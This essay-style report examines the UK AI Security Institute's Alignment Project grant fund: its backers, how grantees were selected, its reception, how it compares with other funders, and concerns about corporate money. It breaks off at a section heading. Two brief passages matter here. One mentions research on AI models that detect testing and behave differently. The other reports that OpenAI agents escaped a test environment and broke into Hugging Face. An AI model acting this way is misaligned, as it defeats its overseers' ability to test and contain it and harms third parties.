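# The Alignment Project: how it was received and how it compares with other funders of AI alignment research

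## What the Alignment Project is and who welcomed it

AI alignment is the work of making AI systems reliably do what people intend, including when the systems are too capable for people to check directly. One problem is that a model that can tell when its developers are testing it may behave well in the test and differently in use, in which case the developers would learn very little from a good test result.

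The Alignment Project is an international fund for research on problems of this kind. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) leads it. AISI is a research organisation inside the government's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. In its first and so far only round, the fund made about £27 million available to 60 projects in eight countries.

### Backers and history

The British government launched the Alignment Project on 30 July 2025 with over £15 million. Researchers could apply for grants of up to £1 million and for a share of up to £5 million in cloud computing credits from Amazon Web Services, according to the UK government's *AI Security Institute launches international coalition to safeguard AI development*. Private funders would also invest in companies with commercial ideas for alignment. Nine organisations backed the AI Security Institute at the launch, and six more had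 joined by February 2026.

| | At the launch, July 2025 | New in February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Governments and public bodies | AISI (lead), Canadian AI Safety Institute, CIFAR, UK Research and Innovation, ARIA | Australia's AI Safety Institute |
| Companies | AWS, Anthropic | OpenAI, Microsoft |
| Philanthropies and investors | Schmidt Sciences, Halcyon Futures, Safe AI Fund | AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, Sympatico Ventures, Renaissance Philanthropy |

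CIFAR, the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research, is a charity, but it is grouped with the public bodies here because Canadian governments support it and it runs the research programme of the Canadian AI Safety Institute. ARIA, the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, also has its own AI safety programme.

These backers seem to share an application process but pay for grants separately. The Canadian contribution, for instance, goes to four Canadian projects, which each receive $165,000 for a year with a possible second year, as Brooks (2026) reports in *CIFAR commits $1M to global AI safety initiative*. The British department funds the grant to a group in Tübingen, Germany.

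Irving (2025), AISI's chief scientist, wrote on Bluesky on 27 November that the fund had about 100 very promising applications and was £13–17 million short of what it needed to pay for them. The new backers closed much of that gap with £12 million, of which £5.6 million came from OpenAI. Ministers announced the enlarged total and the first grants in February 2026, at the close of the AI Impact Summit in India. The UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development* gives no figure for Microsoft.

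The same announcement promised a second round for the summer of 2026, as did AISI, and for a time the fund's research priorities page said applications were expected to reopen then. By early December 2026 AISI had announced no second round. The notice on the fund's website, UK AISI's *The Alignment Project*, now says without giving a reason that a similar programme is unlikely in 2026, and that AISI expects to run other academic grant programmes.

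In June 2026 some of the people who ran the first round helped found a nonprofit, first called Sequent and now Resolution. Its founders were Irving and other researchers from AISI's Alignment Team, together with the research group Timaeus. Clark (2026) reported the launch that month in *Import AI 461*. Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Resolution (fka Sequent)*, mention the fund only as part of the team's record and do not connect their move with the missing round.

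### How AISI chose the 60 projects

Applicants first submitted a short expression of interest, due by 10 September 2025. It allowed up to 500 words on the problem and their approach, up to 500 on deliverables and timetable, and up to 200 on the budget. Applicants also listed five earlier pieces of relevant work. More than 800 applications came from 466 institutions in 42 countries, according to UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*.

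AISI first checked eligibility. Researchers it calls "research sponsors" then judged each remaining entry on five criteria: relevance, feasibility, innovation, actionability (whether the work would yield something others could use) and the team's capacity to deliver. UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025) explains that a proposal had to pass all five and that applicants who failed received no individual feedback. The timetable in UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* left one week between the deadline and the results of this first sift. AISI set that timetable before it knew how many people would apply, and if it kept to it, it had only that week to sift 800 proposals.

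The sift left 101 applicants, who each worked with a research sponsor for three or four weeks on the budget, the work plan and the "theory of change", meaning the argument for how the research would make AI safer. AISI kept the sponsors off the panel that judged the full applications, because someone who has spent a month improving a proposal will usually want it to win. Expert reviewers and a moderation board assessed the full applications in depth, and each backer could also score them by its own criteria. Sixty applications won funding.

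Sixty applicants received grants, out of a total that AISI gives as "800+", so the success rate was slightly below 7.5%. Nearly all the rejections came at the first and quickest stage, a short form. About one applicant in eight got past it, and about six in ten of those shortlisted received a grant.

AISI called the interest in the round extraordinary, and the number of applications shows that a great many researchers want money for this work. It is much weaker evidence that their ideas were good, because the form took little effort, institutions could submit as many distinct proposals as they liked, and AISI encouraged people rejected from its earlier grant schemes to try again. In an appeal for funds, Irving described about 100 of the applications as "very promising", which is the nearest thing to a published judgement of quality across all the applications.

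The winners come from many disciplines. The economists Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT are applying the theory of rules and incentives to AI systems, including what a system should remember and forget. Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli at Stanford are testing a training method whose behaviour follows a known probability distribution, which might make it easier to predict what sort of model it produces. Bei Jiang at the University of Alberta wants to estimate the rate of failures too rare for ordinary testing to catch, with statistical tools that other fields already use for rare events. The Tübingen group studies models that recognise when they are being tested. LawZero, a nonprofit founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, is building a system in which one component proposes hypotheses and another, trained to have as little agency as possible, checks them.

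### The welcome

Almost everyone who publicly praised the fund had a part in it, so their praise is limited as evidence, even if it is sincere.

Ministers spoke first. They were announcing their own governments' spending, and they talked mostly about the economy. Peter Kyle, the British technology secretary at the launch, mentioned protecting the public from the most serious risks of AI, then talked about growth, public services and skilled jobs. In February 2026 Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, described lack of trust as one of the biggest barriers to adopting AI, and alignment research as a way to remove it. David Lammy, the deputy prime minister, also linked safety to realising AI's benefits. Evan Solomon, Canada's AI minister, talked about economic resilience and Canada's standing as a leader in responsible AI.

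Irving, whose institute runs the fund, made a darker argument for it on launch day. Progress on alignment was too slow for the pace of AI development, Irving said, and highly capable systems with the wrong aims could act in ways beyond human control. This is compatible with Narayan's argument, but the two suggest different tests of success. A fund that made businesses more comfortable buying AI might meet Narayan's test without reducing the danger Irving described.

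The fund's advisers also welcomed it. Schmidt Sciences (2025) quoted Zico Kolter, who heads the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University, as saying that the goals of alignment are simple to state but need a great deal of research to make concrete, and that efforts like this one are "fundamental". Kolter sat on the project's advisory board, had a grant from Schmidt Sciences, and sat on the board of OpenAI, which became a backer some months later. On the UK AISI site, Bengio, another adviser, called the fund's research a crucial investment, and LawZero is now among the grantees. AISI had committed to considering conflicts of interest from the first stage, and its published account of the selection describes no role for the advisory board in choosing grantees. Buck Shlegeris, an adviser who runs the research group Redwood Research, was a little more measured and looked forward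 to work that would clarify how severe the risks are as well as reduce them.

Kolter, like Kyle and Irving, was speaking at the launch, before AISI had chosen a single project. These are endorsements of an intention.

Among the backers, Mark Greaves of Schmidt Sciences hoped that the fund would draw able people from other fields into alignment, and judging by the list of winners, it seems to have done so. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, said the company was delighted to take part. Nora Ammann of ARIA looked forward to joint work on mathematically rigorous assurances for advanced systems. OpenAI made the fullest argument, in *Advancing independent research on AI alignment*. It said that AI companies are well placed to do research that needs the most advanced models and a lot of computing power, but have no particular advantage in many other kinds of inquiry. It added that outside teams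 can pursue ideas that fit no company's plans, and that those ideas would matter most if today's dominant methods stopped working. This is a good argument for independent research regardless of who funds it.

The most substantial comment from outside the coalition is a short news item in Transformer, a publication that covers AI. *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* described the launch, which came a week after the White House had called for similar funding, as "yet another endorsement of the legitimacy — and urgency" of solving the alignment problem. It also judged the money a meaningful addition to the field, though small compared with ARIA's own programme. Transformer had no declared stake in the fund, but it disclosed that its main funder was Open Philanthropy, the largest philanthropic funder of alignment research.

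The remark about legitimacy is easier to believe than most of the praise because it does not depend on results. When a government puts public money and ministers' names behind a subject, an economist or a physicist may find it easier to explain to colleagues why they are working on it. The grants to Bergemann, Morris and Silverstein are consistent with this, but also with the simpler explanation that researchers go where there are grants.

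After the awards, the winners' institutions published their own announcements. Alyssa Lefaivre Škopac, who directs trust and safety at the Alberta institute Amii (2026), found the collaboration between governments, industry and philanthropies encouraging. Two Amii researchers had just won grants. The ELLIS Institute (2026) in Tübingen said it was proud and that the money would pay for five full-time researchers for two years. Stanford MS&E's *MS&E faculty among AI Alignment Project awardees* only describes the two projects that involve the department's professors. Universities announce most grants this way, so these pages are better evidence of what the money funded than of what anyone thought of the fund.

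There was very little other reaction. The press mainly repeated what the backers had said. Business Today's *OpenAI commits $7.5 million to independent AI alignment research fund* (2026) follows OpenAI's statement, and Government Technology's *OpenAI and Microsoft join AI Alignment project* reproduces the list of partners and the ministers' quotations. There was also little discussion on the online forums that alignment researchers use. On LessWrong, the best known of them, *Alex HT's Shortform* urged readers to apply, and the only reply pointed out a missing link on the application page. A short note about the launch on a neighbouring forum drew no comments.

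The lack of public comment is hard to interpret. Many of the people best able to judge the fund could also have applied to it, which gave them a reason not to criticise it. Or they may have seen it as an ordinary grant programme and felt no need to comment.

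## How its money and terms compare, and whether it is too small

Researchers seeking money for alignment work in 2025 and 2026 could also apply to three other programmes. Open Philanthropy's *A Call for AI Safety Research* was a request for proposals that closed in April 2025, seven months before the funder renamed itself Coefficient Giving. Schmidt Sciences ran two calls. It announced the results of the first in *New $10 Million AI Safety Science Program Launched for Foundational Research* (2025) and invited proposals for the second, the Science of Trustworthy AI, in 2026. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* dates from 2024 and has the largest stated budget of the four.

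OpenAI valued its $7.5 million grant to the Alignment Project at about £5.6 million, which implies $1.34 to the pound. The conversions below use that rate.

| | Alignment Project | Open Philanthropy's 2025 call | Schmidt Sciences | ARIA's Safeguarded AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total money | Over £27 million (about $36 million) | About $40 million planned | $10 million for the first round; no total for 2026 | £59 million (about $79 million) |
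| Grant size | £50,000 to £1 million, in some cases more | $50,000 to $5 million | In 2026, up to $1 million, or $1–5 million and above | No general range |
| Number of awards | 60 | No figure for the call alone | 27 in the first round; none announced for 2026 | A "small number" expected from the current call |
| Who may apply | Universities, nonprofits and companies in any country | Experts and newcomers, existing and new organisations | In 2026, universities, national laboratories, institutes and nonprofits in any country | Universities, companies and nonprofits, alone or in teams |
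| How to apply | Form of up to 1,200 words, then a full application | 300-word expression of interest, then a full proposal | In 2026, a proposal by 17 May | A proposal at any time, with quarterly reviews |
| Extras | Computing credits and an AISI researcher as adviser | Money for computing and access to AI models | Computing, software engineers and credits for AI models | Outside experts who attack each system to test it |
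| Status in December 2026 | Closed | Closed | Closed | Open |

ARIA's programme is the only one still taking applications. Its current call is for security-critical software with machine-checked proofs, so it would not cover new research into why models deceive their developers.

The four programmes differ most in how large a single grant can be. A million pounds pays for a small team for a year or two. Open Philanthropy offered up to $5 million and was willing to start a new academic laboratory or research organisation. Schmidt Sciences wrote in 2026 that it was most interested in ambitious proposals of $1 million or more. The Alignment Project was set up to fund projects, which UK AISI recommended should last 6 to 24 months, or 4 to 6 months where AISI itself was paying. AISI would not cover staff training or equipment meant to outlast the project.

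It also paid monthly in arrears, after reports on milestones, though UK AISI's terms allowed a single advance payment in exceptional cases. A university can cover salaries while it waits, but a nonprofit with two employees may struggle to. Companies could expect an equity investment instead of a grant. But every project had access to an AISI researcher, typically through a monthly call. This may have been very valuable to an economist or physicist new to the subject, and the other three funding calls offered nothing quite like it.

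### What the totals count

The table's first row mixes different kinds of sums. Open Philanthropy's $40 million was what it planned to spend, and it said at the outset that it could spend substantially more if the applications were good enough. It has not published a total for the call. Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) reports that all its giving to technical AI safety came to $157 million in 2025, across more than 200 grants, up from $46 million the year before, and partly attributes the increase to the call. The increase of $111 million is nearly three times the call's planned spending, but an unknown share of it went to grants unrelated to the call.

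Schmidt Sciences' first round averaged about $370,000 a project. More awards followed, including one of $300,000 to a researcher at the University of Washington, according to Tech Policy Lab's *Co-Director receives Schmidt Sciences award* (2026). Decisions on the 2026 call were due that summer, but the news list on Schmidt Sciences' home page in November did not mention any. ARIA's £59 million is a budget. At one point it included £18 million for a single nonprofit, but ARIA later cancelled that award.

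The UK government said in February 2026 that £27 million was "now available" through the Alignment Project, but according to the fund's website, which UK AISI runs, more than £27 million has been awarded. That is an average of about £450,000 (about $600,000) for each of 60 projects. Grant sizes vary widely, and the four Canadian grants of $165,000 a year are well below the average.

It is also unclear whether the £27 million includes computing credits. At the launch, the UK government listed up to £5 million in Amazon credits separately from the grants. UK AISI told applicants it had £15 million to distribute to projects and, elsewhere in the same document, that the programme had a "substantial compute budget". Both statements suggest that the credits were additional to the £27 million. If they were included, the cash would come to about £22 million, or £370,000 a project, and less if Microsoft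 also gave credits. The founders of Resolution, some of whom ran the fund, call it "the £30m Alignment Project". They may be rounding up or counting something that the official total leaves out.

### Is it too small?

When the fund had only £15 million, Transformer wrote that this was small compared with ARIA's £59 million. *Notes on UK AISI Alignment Project*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, said that £15 million did not seem huge and was presumably less than Open Philanthropy spent on AI safety in a year.

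The fund's growth to £27 million made the comparison with ARIA much weaker, because it raised the fund from a quarter of ARIA's budget to nearly half. ARIA has also since turned towards security software, so the two now pay for rather different work. The fund is still small compared with Open Philanthropy, which gave more than four times as much to technical safety in 2025.

The Alignment Project's original £15 million, about $20 million, was less than half of what Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, spent on the field in 2024 by its own figure. Transformer also made the best argument that the fund was large. It estimated that Open Philanthropy had funded around $12 million of technical alignment and oversight work that year, which would mean the fund started out larger than a year's spending by the field's biggest philanthropic funder. But Coefficient Giving's figure is almost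 four times that estimate, so the argument mostly fails. Transformer may have counted a narrower set of grants, or only those that Open Philanthropy had made public by then.

OpenAI wrote in February 2026 that its contribution helped make the fund one of the largest dedicated efforts for independent alignment research to date. This was fair as a comparison with other single calls for proposals, since the fund's $36 million is close to the $40 million that Open Philanthropy had planned for its own call. But OpenAI was praising a fund it had just joined, and the ranking was soon out of date, because within five months a single organisation had received more than four times as much.

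Quinn made a harsher comparison in *OpenAI and Microsoft Join UK Effort to Rein In Rogue AI*, an article for the technology news site DIGIT. Quinn called £27 million a rounding error next to the trillions going into AI development, and wondered how seriously the backers took the effort. Every other programme in the table is also tiny next to that spending. The comparison shows how little society spends on alignment relative to AI as a whole, but not how much more alignment research anyone could usefully pay for.

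To judge whether the fund is too small, we would need to know how many good projects went without money. The £13–17 million that Irving was seeking in November 2025 would have brought the fund to £28–32 million, enough by his estimate for about 100 projects. The fund came very close to that total but paid for 60. Perhaps the final panel rejected many of the 101 shortlisted applications on their merits, or the projects cost more than Irving expected. OpenAI said that its £5.6 million grant would allow more of the already vetted projects to go ahead, and that sum pays for about 12 projects at the average grant. So extra money did buy extra research in the first round. It is less clear whether another £15 million would have bought much more, because AISI has not said how many of the 41 unsuccessful finalists it would have liked to fund.

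### The case for one large organisation

Some of the people who ran the fund have since chosen a very different way to spend money on alignment. Irving and the other founders launched Resolution in June 2026 and planned a single organisation with a main office in Berkeley and 40 to 80 full-time staff within two years. They hoped to raise $100–150 million initially.

In July, Resolution announced a $160 million grant from Coefficient Giving, its only funder so far. Of this, $108 million is firm and $52 million depends on how well Resolution hires and how much computing it needs. Alexander Berger, Coefficient's chief executive, called it "our biggest AI technical safety grant yet", according to Pirate Wires' *Resolution lands $160M commitment* (2026). The firm part alone is three times the Alignment Project's total. The full amount slightly exceeds Coefficient's total giving to technical safety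 in 2025, although Resolution may well take several years to spend it.

The founders' argument for size starts from their belief that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, could arrive within a few years. They write that several small nonprofits already work on alignment theory, but that none has yet changed how companies build the most advanced models, and that there may be only two or three years left to do so. Groups that share ideas every six months would have about six exchanges in three years, as many as people working in the same building can have in a week.

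They expect these exchanges to matter because a partial result in one area can fill a gap in another. One of their examples is debate, a proposed training method in which AI systems argue against each other in front of a judge. Game theorists might show that a debate is safe once each side has settled on its best strategy, but that result would be useless if practical training never reached those strategies. People who study how neural networks learn would have to find out whether it does. Under the Alignment Project, the game theorist and the learning theorist would probably have held separate grants in separate countries.

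Part of the case for a large organisation is cost. Resolution wants AI systems to do much of the research, which takes a lot of computing power and good engineers to run it. AI companies now hold back some of their best models for long periods, and they may refuse to share them with outsiders whose security is weak. Strong security is expensive for a team of five but affordable when many teams share the cost. The founders add, "more crassly", that a big organisation is an easier target for donors.

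In the July announcement, they complained that much relevant research happens "at academic speed or in small nonprofits" while AI companies work with faster feedback and more resources. They still expected great research to continue in such places. They did not mention the Alignment Project, but their description fits much of the work it funded.

The plan has drawbacks, and the founders concede several. Experienced researchers who could lead new teams are already scarce, and Resolution will compete with other employers for them, offering pay well above nonprofit and academic norms. It does not plan to hire people who still need a lot of mentoring, and the founders worry that this will leave fewer openings for beginners. A large organisation may also draw donations away from small ones. The founders intend to speak up for smaller groups with funders, and the Coefficient grant includes a small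 budget for passing money on.

It is also risky for so much to depend on the judgement of a few people. Sixty teams in eight countries are unlikely to all make the same mistake. Resolution will let its research directors choose their own direction and staff, but they all report to Irving. The founders complain that safety research inside AI companies has collapsed into too few ideas, and admit that the same could happen to them.

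### Money, people or time

A bigger Alignment Project would have helped if alignment research is held back mainly by a shortage of money. If the main shortage is of experienced researchers, some of the extra money would have gone to competing for the same people and the rest to weaker proposals.

According to Coefficient Giving, the field in early 2025 had useful research directions but was short of both funding and talent. Since then, its staff have put much more weight on the shortage of people, especially of grantmakers. Mendel (2025), in *Three things that surprised me about technical grantmaking*, wrote that Coefficient's technical safety team was on course to make over $140 million of grants that year with only three people to investigate them. That is about $47 million each, so one grantmaker was handling more money than the entire Alignment Project. By May 2026 a colleague was arguing,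 in *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, that each unfilled job usually leaves millions of dollars unspent for another year. Coefficient had closed one of its calls for proposals because it needed the staff for other work. The same post expected about $1 billion of AI grants in 2026, although another Coefficient recruiting notice spread roughly that sum across AI safety and the prevention of catastrophic pandemics.

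All of these were job advertisements, in which an employer has good reason to stress a shortage of staff, and some readers were unconvinced. One commenter named five organisations that could each make good use of another $10 million. The commenter also said that another funder hires temporary grantmakers who move millions of dollars after a month or two of study, and asked why Coefficient couldn't do the same if that worked. Coefficient replied that some organisations could spend more, but not well enough to meet its standard, and that others were waiting for a review it had no staff to carry out. It also said that some were trying to depend less on Coefficient, and that money from other funders was harder to find.

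The dominance of one philanthropic funder is a good argument for the Alignment Project. The project's £27 million is allocated by different people using different criteria, so it matters more than would be expected from its share of total funding.

Resolution's grant also points to a shortage of people. Coefficient made part of the $52 million depend on hiring, probably because it doubted that hiring would be easy.

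The funders also differ in speed. Resolution went from a first conversation with Coefficient to a confirmed grant in six weeks. Open Philanthropy's 2025 call aimed to give decisions within about two months. AISI planned to decide eight to ten weeks after its September deadline, but ministers announced the grants more than five months after that deadline. A shortage of money may have caused some of that delay, since Irving was still trying to raise funds in late November.

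How much those months matter depends on when one expects superintelligence. A two-year project that began in early 2026 will finish in 2028, about when Resolution's founders fear time could run out. If they are right, the first round may be most of what the fund can contribute. If there are decades left, the slower work of bringing economists, statisticians and physicists into the field looks much more valuable, and Resolution does not plan to train beginners.

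The evidence for a shortage of experienced people is stronger than for a shortage of money, at least since 2025. Most of it comes from one funder, but that funder has supported its claim with a conditional grant as well as job advertisements. A second Alignment Project round twice the size of the first would have needed many more researchers to review proposals and advise the winners, and some of those who did this work in the first round have now left for Resolution.

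## Whether money from AI companies compromises the fund

Four of the Alignment Project's backers are companies that develop AI or sell the computing power it runs on. OpenAI gave about £5.6 million, roughly a fifth of the £27 million total. Amazon Web Services (AWS) and Anthropic provided computing resources, according to City AM's *UK backs global AI safety plan with AWS and Anthropic*. There seems to be no public figure for Anthropic's contribution, and Microsoft's is also undisclosed. The fund's website, which UK AISI runs, lists the backers but not how much each gave.

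According to UK AISI, the February 2026 expansion brought in £12 million. Microsoft and four other new backers presumably provided the £6.4 million that did not come from OpenAI. Even if Microsoft gave nearly all of that, it and OpenAI together provided no more than about 44% of the £27 million fund. If the £27 million also includes Amazon's credits of up to £5 million, the three companies' share could be over half.

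AISI does not appear to have published a list of which backer pays for which project. Outsiders know who funded a few of the 60 grants, such as the Canadian ones, but cannot tell who funded most of them.

### The objection

When the fund launched in July 2025, City AM wrote that the "heavy reliance on corporate partners raises further questions about independence", without explaining what might go wrong. "Heavy" was an exaggeration at the time. AWS and Anthropic were the only AI companies involved, and the article also counted the philanthropy Schmidt Sciences and the public funder UK Research and Innovation as "industry players". The description fits better now that OpenAI and Microsoft have joined.

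Capacity's *OpenAI and Microsoft boost UK AI Alignment Project* (2026) reported a different complaint. Mark Boost, who runs the British cloud provider Civo, commended the initiative but warned against letting British AI depend too much on large foreign technology companies, which could influence how the country's data is governed. Civo competes with Amazon and Microsoft. His complaint is mostly about who owns data centres, which matters less for a grant to study game theory than for storing hospital records.

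No named critic in civil society or academia seems to have objected specifically to the fund taking money from AI companies. The closest criticism is perhaps the AI Now Institute's *AI Now statement on the UK AI Safety Institute transition*, but it was about AISI's partnership with the defence ministry and came out five months before the fund existed.

Academics have made the general argument, though, and it applies here. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (2025) points out that technology companies control the data scientists need to study their products and pay for much of the research, even though the results might lead governments to regulate those companies. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) compares them to the tobacco industry and argues that a powerful industry facing regulation has an interest in corrupting the evidence to deny risks and delay action.

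The tobacco comparison fits badly in one respect, because OpenAI's announcement did not deny the risk and called alignment a problem "of unprecedented importance". A more plausible bias would be towards the conclusion that alignment is a serious but solvable problem, and that the solution is more research while development continues. Companies could accept that conclusion much more easily than good evidence that nobody can make the next generation of systems safe. A company also gets some benefit from its donation even if it never influences a grant, because its name appears beside the government's in an announcement about safety.

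This leaves three concerns. Companies could steer the money towards projects they like, researchers could avoid findings that would annoy a sponsor, or AISI could go easier on companies whose models it also tests.

### Choosing the projects

OpenAI responds to the first worry by saying that its grant neither creates a selection process nor influences the existing one, and only increases the number of already vetted projects that can go ahead. The dates partly support this. Applicants had to submit full proposals by mid-October 2025, four months before OpenAI announced its grant, and AISI had written the research priorities before that. OpenAI's case for outside research is also somewhat reassuring, because a company that only wanted more research of its own kind could have spent the money on its own staff.

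But somebody still had to decide which of the vetted projects the extra money would pay for. OpenAI had some say if it chose the projects from the list, and none if AISI went down the list in ranked order. AISI has not explained which happened.

OpenAI's assurance also covers only OpenAI. Anthropic and AWS had joined before the first application arrived, so they were among the backers entitled to score the full applications. Under UK AISI's guidance, the final decisions would be based on these reviews. It isn't known whether either company scored any applications, or what criteria it used. It is reasonable for a funder to want to read what it pays for, and the Canadian or Australian government could have done the same. Still, because the fund promotes independent research, this rule needs explaining more than any other. AISI could settle much of the matter by publishing the scores or saying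 that the companies gave none.

Some advisory board members also have other roles connected to AI companies or to the fund. Kolter was on OpenAI's board before the fund launched, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *Kolter Joins New $10M AI Safety Science Program*. Bengio, whose nonprofit LawZero won a grant, also advises AISI itself. Another adviser, Sydney Levine, is a research scientist at Google DeepMind, which is not a backer. UK AISI says the advisers' job is to "guide the direction and research focus" of the fund. When the UK government announced OpenAI's money and the grants, it listed Kolter and Bengio by their university posts and did not mention OpenAI's board or LawZero. AISI did name Bengio as LawZero's founder in its own announcement of the awards.

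There is no evidence that either overlap affected a decision. In a field this small, a board of experts with no ties to any company or applicant would probably lack some of the best people. The usual remedy is recusal, where people with an interest in a decision take no part in it. UK AISI makes a general promise in its application documents to consider conflicts of interest, but the documents contain no rule about when an adviser or funder must step aside.

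### Findings a sponsor would dislike

The contract matters most for the second worry, since researchers who need permission to publish are not independent. The standard agreement from DSIT, AISI's parent department, is fairly reassuring. Grantees own what they produce, though the department gets a permanent, free licence to use it in support of other projects. It may pass that licence on, so a company could in principle end up using the results. The grant can cover the cost of publishing and publicising the research. Grantees may not spend the money on lobbying, but they may give evidence to Parliament and answer government consultations, so someone who found a dangerous flaw in a company's model could still tell ministers.

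The agreement gives the government a good deal of power over grantees. The government can end a grant with 30 working days' notice, and can suspend payments if an employee brings the department into disrepute. Grantees must also have procedures for handling actual or perceived conflicts of interest, but neither this requirement nor the government's powers give companies any rights.

However, these terms apply only to projects the department funds. Other backers may use different agreements, which do not appear to be public. UK AISI told applicants that any restrictions on publication would depend on the project and its funder, and advised them to check the funder's requirements before releasing results. Projects with venture capital might face extra limits to protect commercial information. It is therefore unclear whether all 60 teams can publish freely or a few face restrictions.

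Even without a restrictive contract, researchers may hold back because they hope for another grant. The best evidence on sponsorship comes from medicine. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues, 2017) combined 75 papers comparing company-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with other studies. Those papers covered more than 8,000 trials, according to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*. Sponsored studies were 27% more likely to find that the sponsor's product worked. In the six papers that checked this, sponsored studies' conclusions also matched their own results less often. Flaws detected by the usual checks on method did not explain the difference, which suggests that careful reviewers could miss this kind of bias in alignment research too.

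Those studies mostly concern companies testing their own products, whereas the Alignment Project mixes company money with public and philanthropic money. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* gives a rough idea of how much mixed funding might help. Among 409 trials with some industry sponsorship, the results favoured the sponsor's product in 92% of those funded by companies alone and 80% of those with mixed funding. The difference may arise because other funders restrain the company, or because companies pay the full cost of testing the products they are most confident about.

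Early-stage research may be different again. *Nonindustry-Sponsored Preclinical Studies on Statins Yield Greater Efficacy Estimates Than Industry-Sponsored Studies* combined 49 animal studies of statins, a class of heart drugs, and found that the company-funded ones reported smaller benefits. Authors with company money were still somewhat more likely to draw favourable conclusions (18 studies out of 19, against 21 out of 28), although this could be chance. One explanation for the smaller benefits is that a company loses money if misleading early results lead it to pay for expensive human trials. An AI company that plans to rely on an alignment method has a similar reason to want accurate research on that method, but much less reason to want accurate research on whether it should stop developing AI.

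The evidence on AI research is weaker than the medical evidence. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (Gnewuch and Ruas, 2025) examined about 49,800 papers from ten leading AI conferences between 1998 and 2022, and identified their funders from the acknowledgements. The share with company funding rose from under 2% before 2015 to 11% in 2020, then fell to 9% in 2022. Of the company-funded papers published from 2018 onwards, 12% were highly cited, compared with 4% of those with other funding and 2% of those with none. Company-funded papers also tended to cite each other and more recent work.

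These figures could be the result of companies drawing a field's attention towards their own interests, or of companies funding groups that were already successful. Gnewuch and Ruas measured citations and did not check whether papers reached conclusions that suited their funders, so the study cannot show whether OpenAI's money would bias a grantee's findings.

Neither literature covers a pooled fund in which a government body chooses the projects. The medical results give a reason to expect some bias when a company pays for a study of its own product, but AISI's role should reduce it. Many of the grants involve no company's product. The Tübingen group's project, on models that recognise when they are being tested, is closer to the medical case because its results could embarrass particular developers. The British government is paying for that project, which is preferable to a developer paying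 for it.

Computing credits may create more dependence than cash, because a university can replace a lost grant from another source but can get access to Anthropic's models only from Anthropic or a business that resells them. *Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024* (2025), a study of research on language processing, argues that universities are vulnerable because they rely on companies for data and computing power.

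Refusing the money would also have a drawback. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) compared five AI companies with six leading American universities and found that the companies published fewer papers on generative AI but dominated citations in safety and reliability research. Without OpenAI's grant, the fund would have supported about a dozen fewer outside projects, and the companies' own researchers would have had even more influence over the subject.

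### AISI and the companies it tests

AISI evaluates models from OpenAI and Anthropic, both of which now contribute to its fund. Their contributions are too small to give either company much influence over AISI. AISI says it has £66 million a year, so OpenAI's one-off £5.6 million equals about a twelfth of one year's budget. OpenAI's money also goes to outside researchers, not to AISI's staff.

Access to models gives AI companies much more influence than money does. UK AISI has thanked OpenAI and Anthropic for the "in-depth model access" it needed to test their safeguards, including non-public tools and details. City AM pointed out that such arrangements are voluntary. A company that disliked AISI's findings could give it less access next time, whether or not it had given money to the Alignment Project. AISI's senior staff also have links to the companies. Jade Leung, its chief technology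 officer, led the governance team at OpenAI, and Irving led teams at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Their experience may make them sympathetic to the companies, but it may also help them know where to look for problems.

So the fund adds a little to a dependence that already existed. A legal right to test models would reduce that dependence far more than returning OpenAI's money, which would have almost no effect.

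### Other funders' ties

Most of the alternatives also have ties to the technology industry. Eric Schmidt, who founded Schmidt Sciences with Wendy Schmidt, is a former chief executive of Google. OpenAI gives researchers in Schmidt Sciences' AI Safety Science programme access to its models, according to Carnegie Mellon University, and Kolter is one of those researchers. Schmidt Sciences has also supported Bengio's safety research. Kolter and Bengio, the two advisers with overlapping roles at the Alignment Project, therefore also have links to Schmidt Sciences, one of the project's philanthropic backers.

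Nearly all of Coefficient Giving's money comes from the Facebook fortune of Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, according to TNW's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI’s rogue agents runs on a $36m grant*. Facebook's parent company, Meta, also develops AI. "We're definitely not the Anthropic Foundation," Coefficient's Alexander Berger told the news site Semafor. But Berger expects people made rich by AI to add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if OpenAI and Anthropic list their shares. TNW argues that the money for checking AI companies would then rise and fall with the companies' value, and could shrink in a crash, when the checks were most needed.

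The nonprofit in TNW's headline is Redwood Research, run by the fund's adviser Shlegeris. After OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI invited Redwood's chief scientist and two researchers from another nonprofit, METR, to investigate on its premises for six days. Coefficient had given Redwood about $36.6 million in November 2025. This philanthropic funding made Redwood financially independent of OpenAI, but Redwood still needed OpenAI to grant it access for the investigation.

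Of the four programmes, ARIA's Safeguarded AI is the least open to influence from AI companies' money, because it spends public money. It depends instead on ministers and their budgets, and those ministers want AI companies to invest in Britain.

The founders of Resolution considered joining an AI company, which would have given them easier access to models, but decided against it. Some of their research aims to find out whether alignment is harder than people hope. "We might need to yell," they wrote, and they thought it would be easier to do so from outside. They also feared being drawn into the urgent, mostly experimental work that occupies the companies' safety teams. Both reasons concern working for a company, which has far more control over its employees than over a professor whose grant it helps to pay for through AISI. A tenured professor can also speak out if the grant agreement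 allows it.

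## Whether the fund was right to favour theory

Most safety research at AI companies is empirical, meaning that researchers train, test or inspect actual models. The Alignment Project funds such work too, but it gave unusual prominence to theory, meaning research that looks for proofs, mathematical models or general principles explaining when a method is safe. A good theory might let people predict whether a method will still work on systems far more capable than today's. But the theory might arrive too late to be useful, or describe an idealised AI too unlike the systems people build.

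### What the four programmes study

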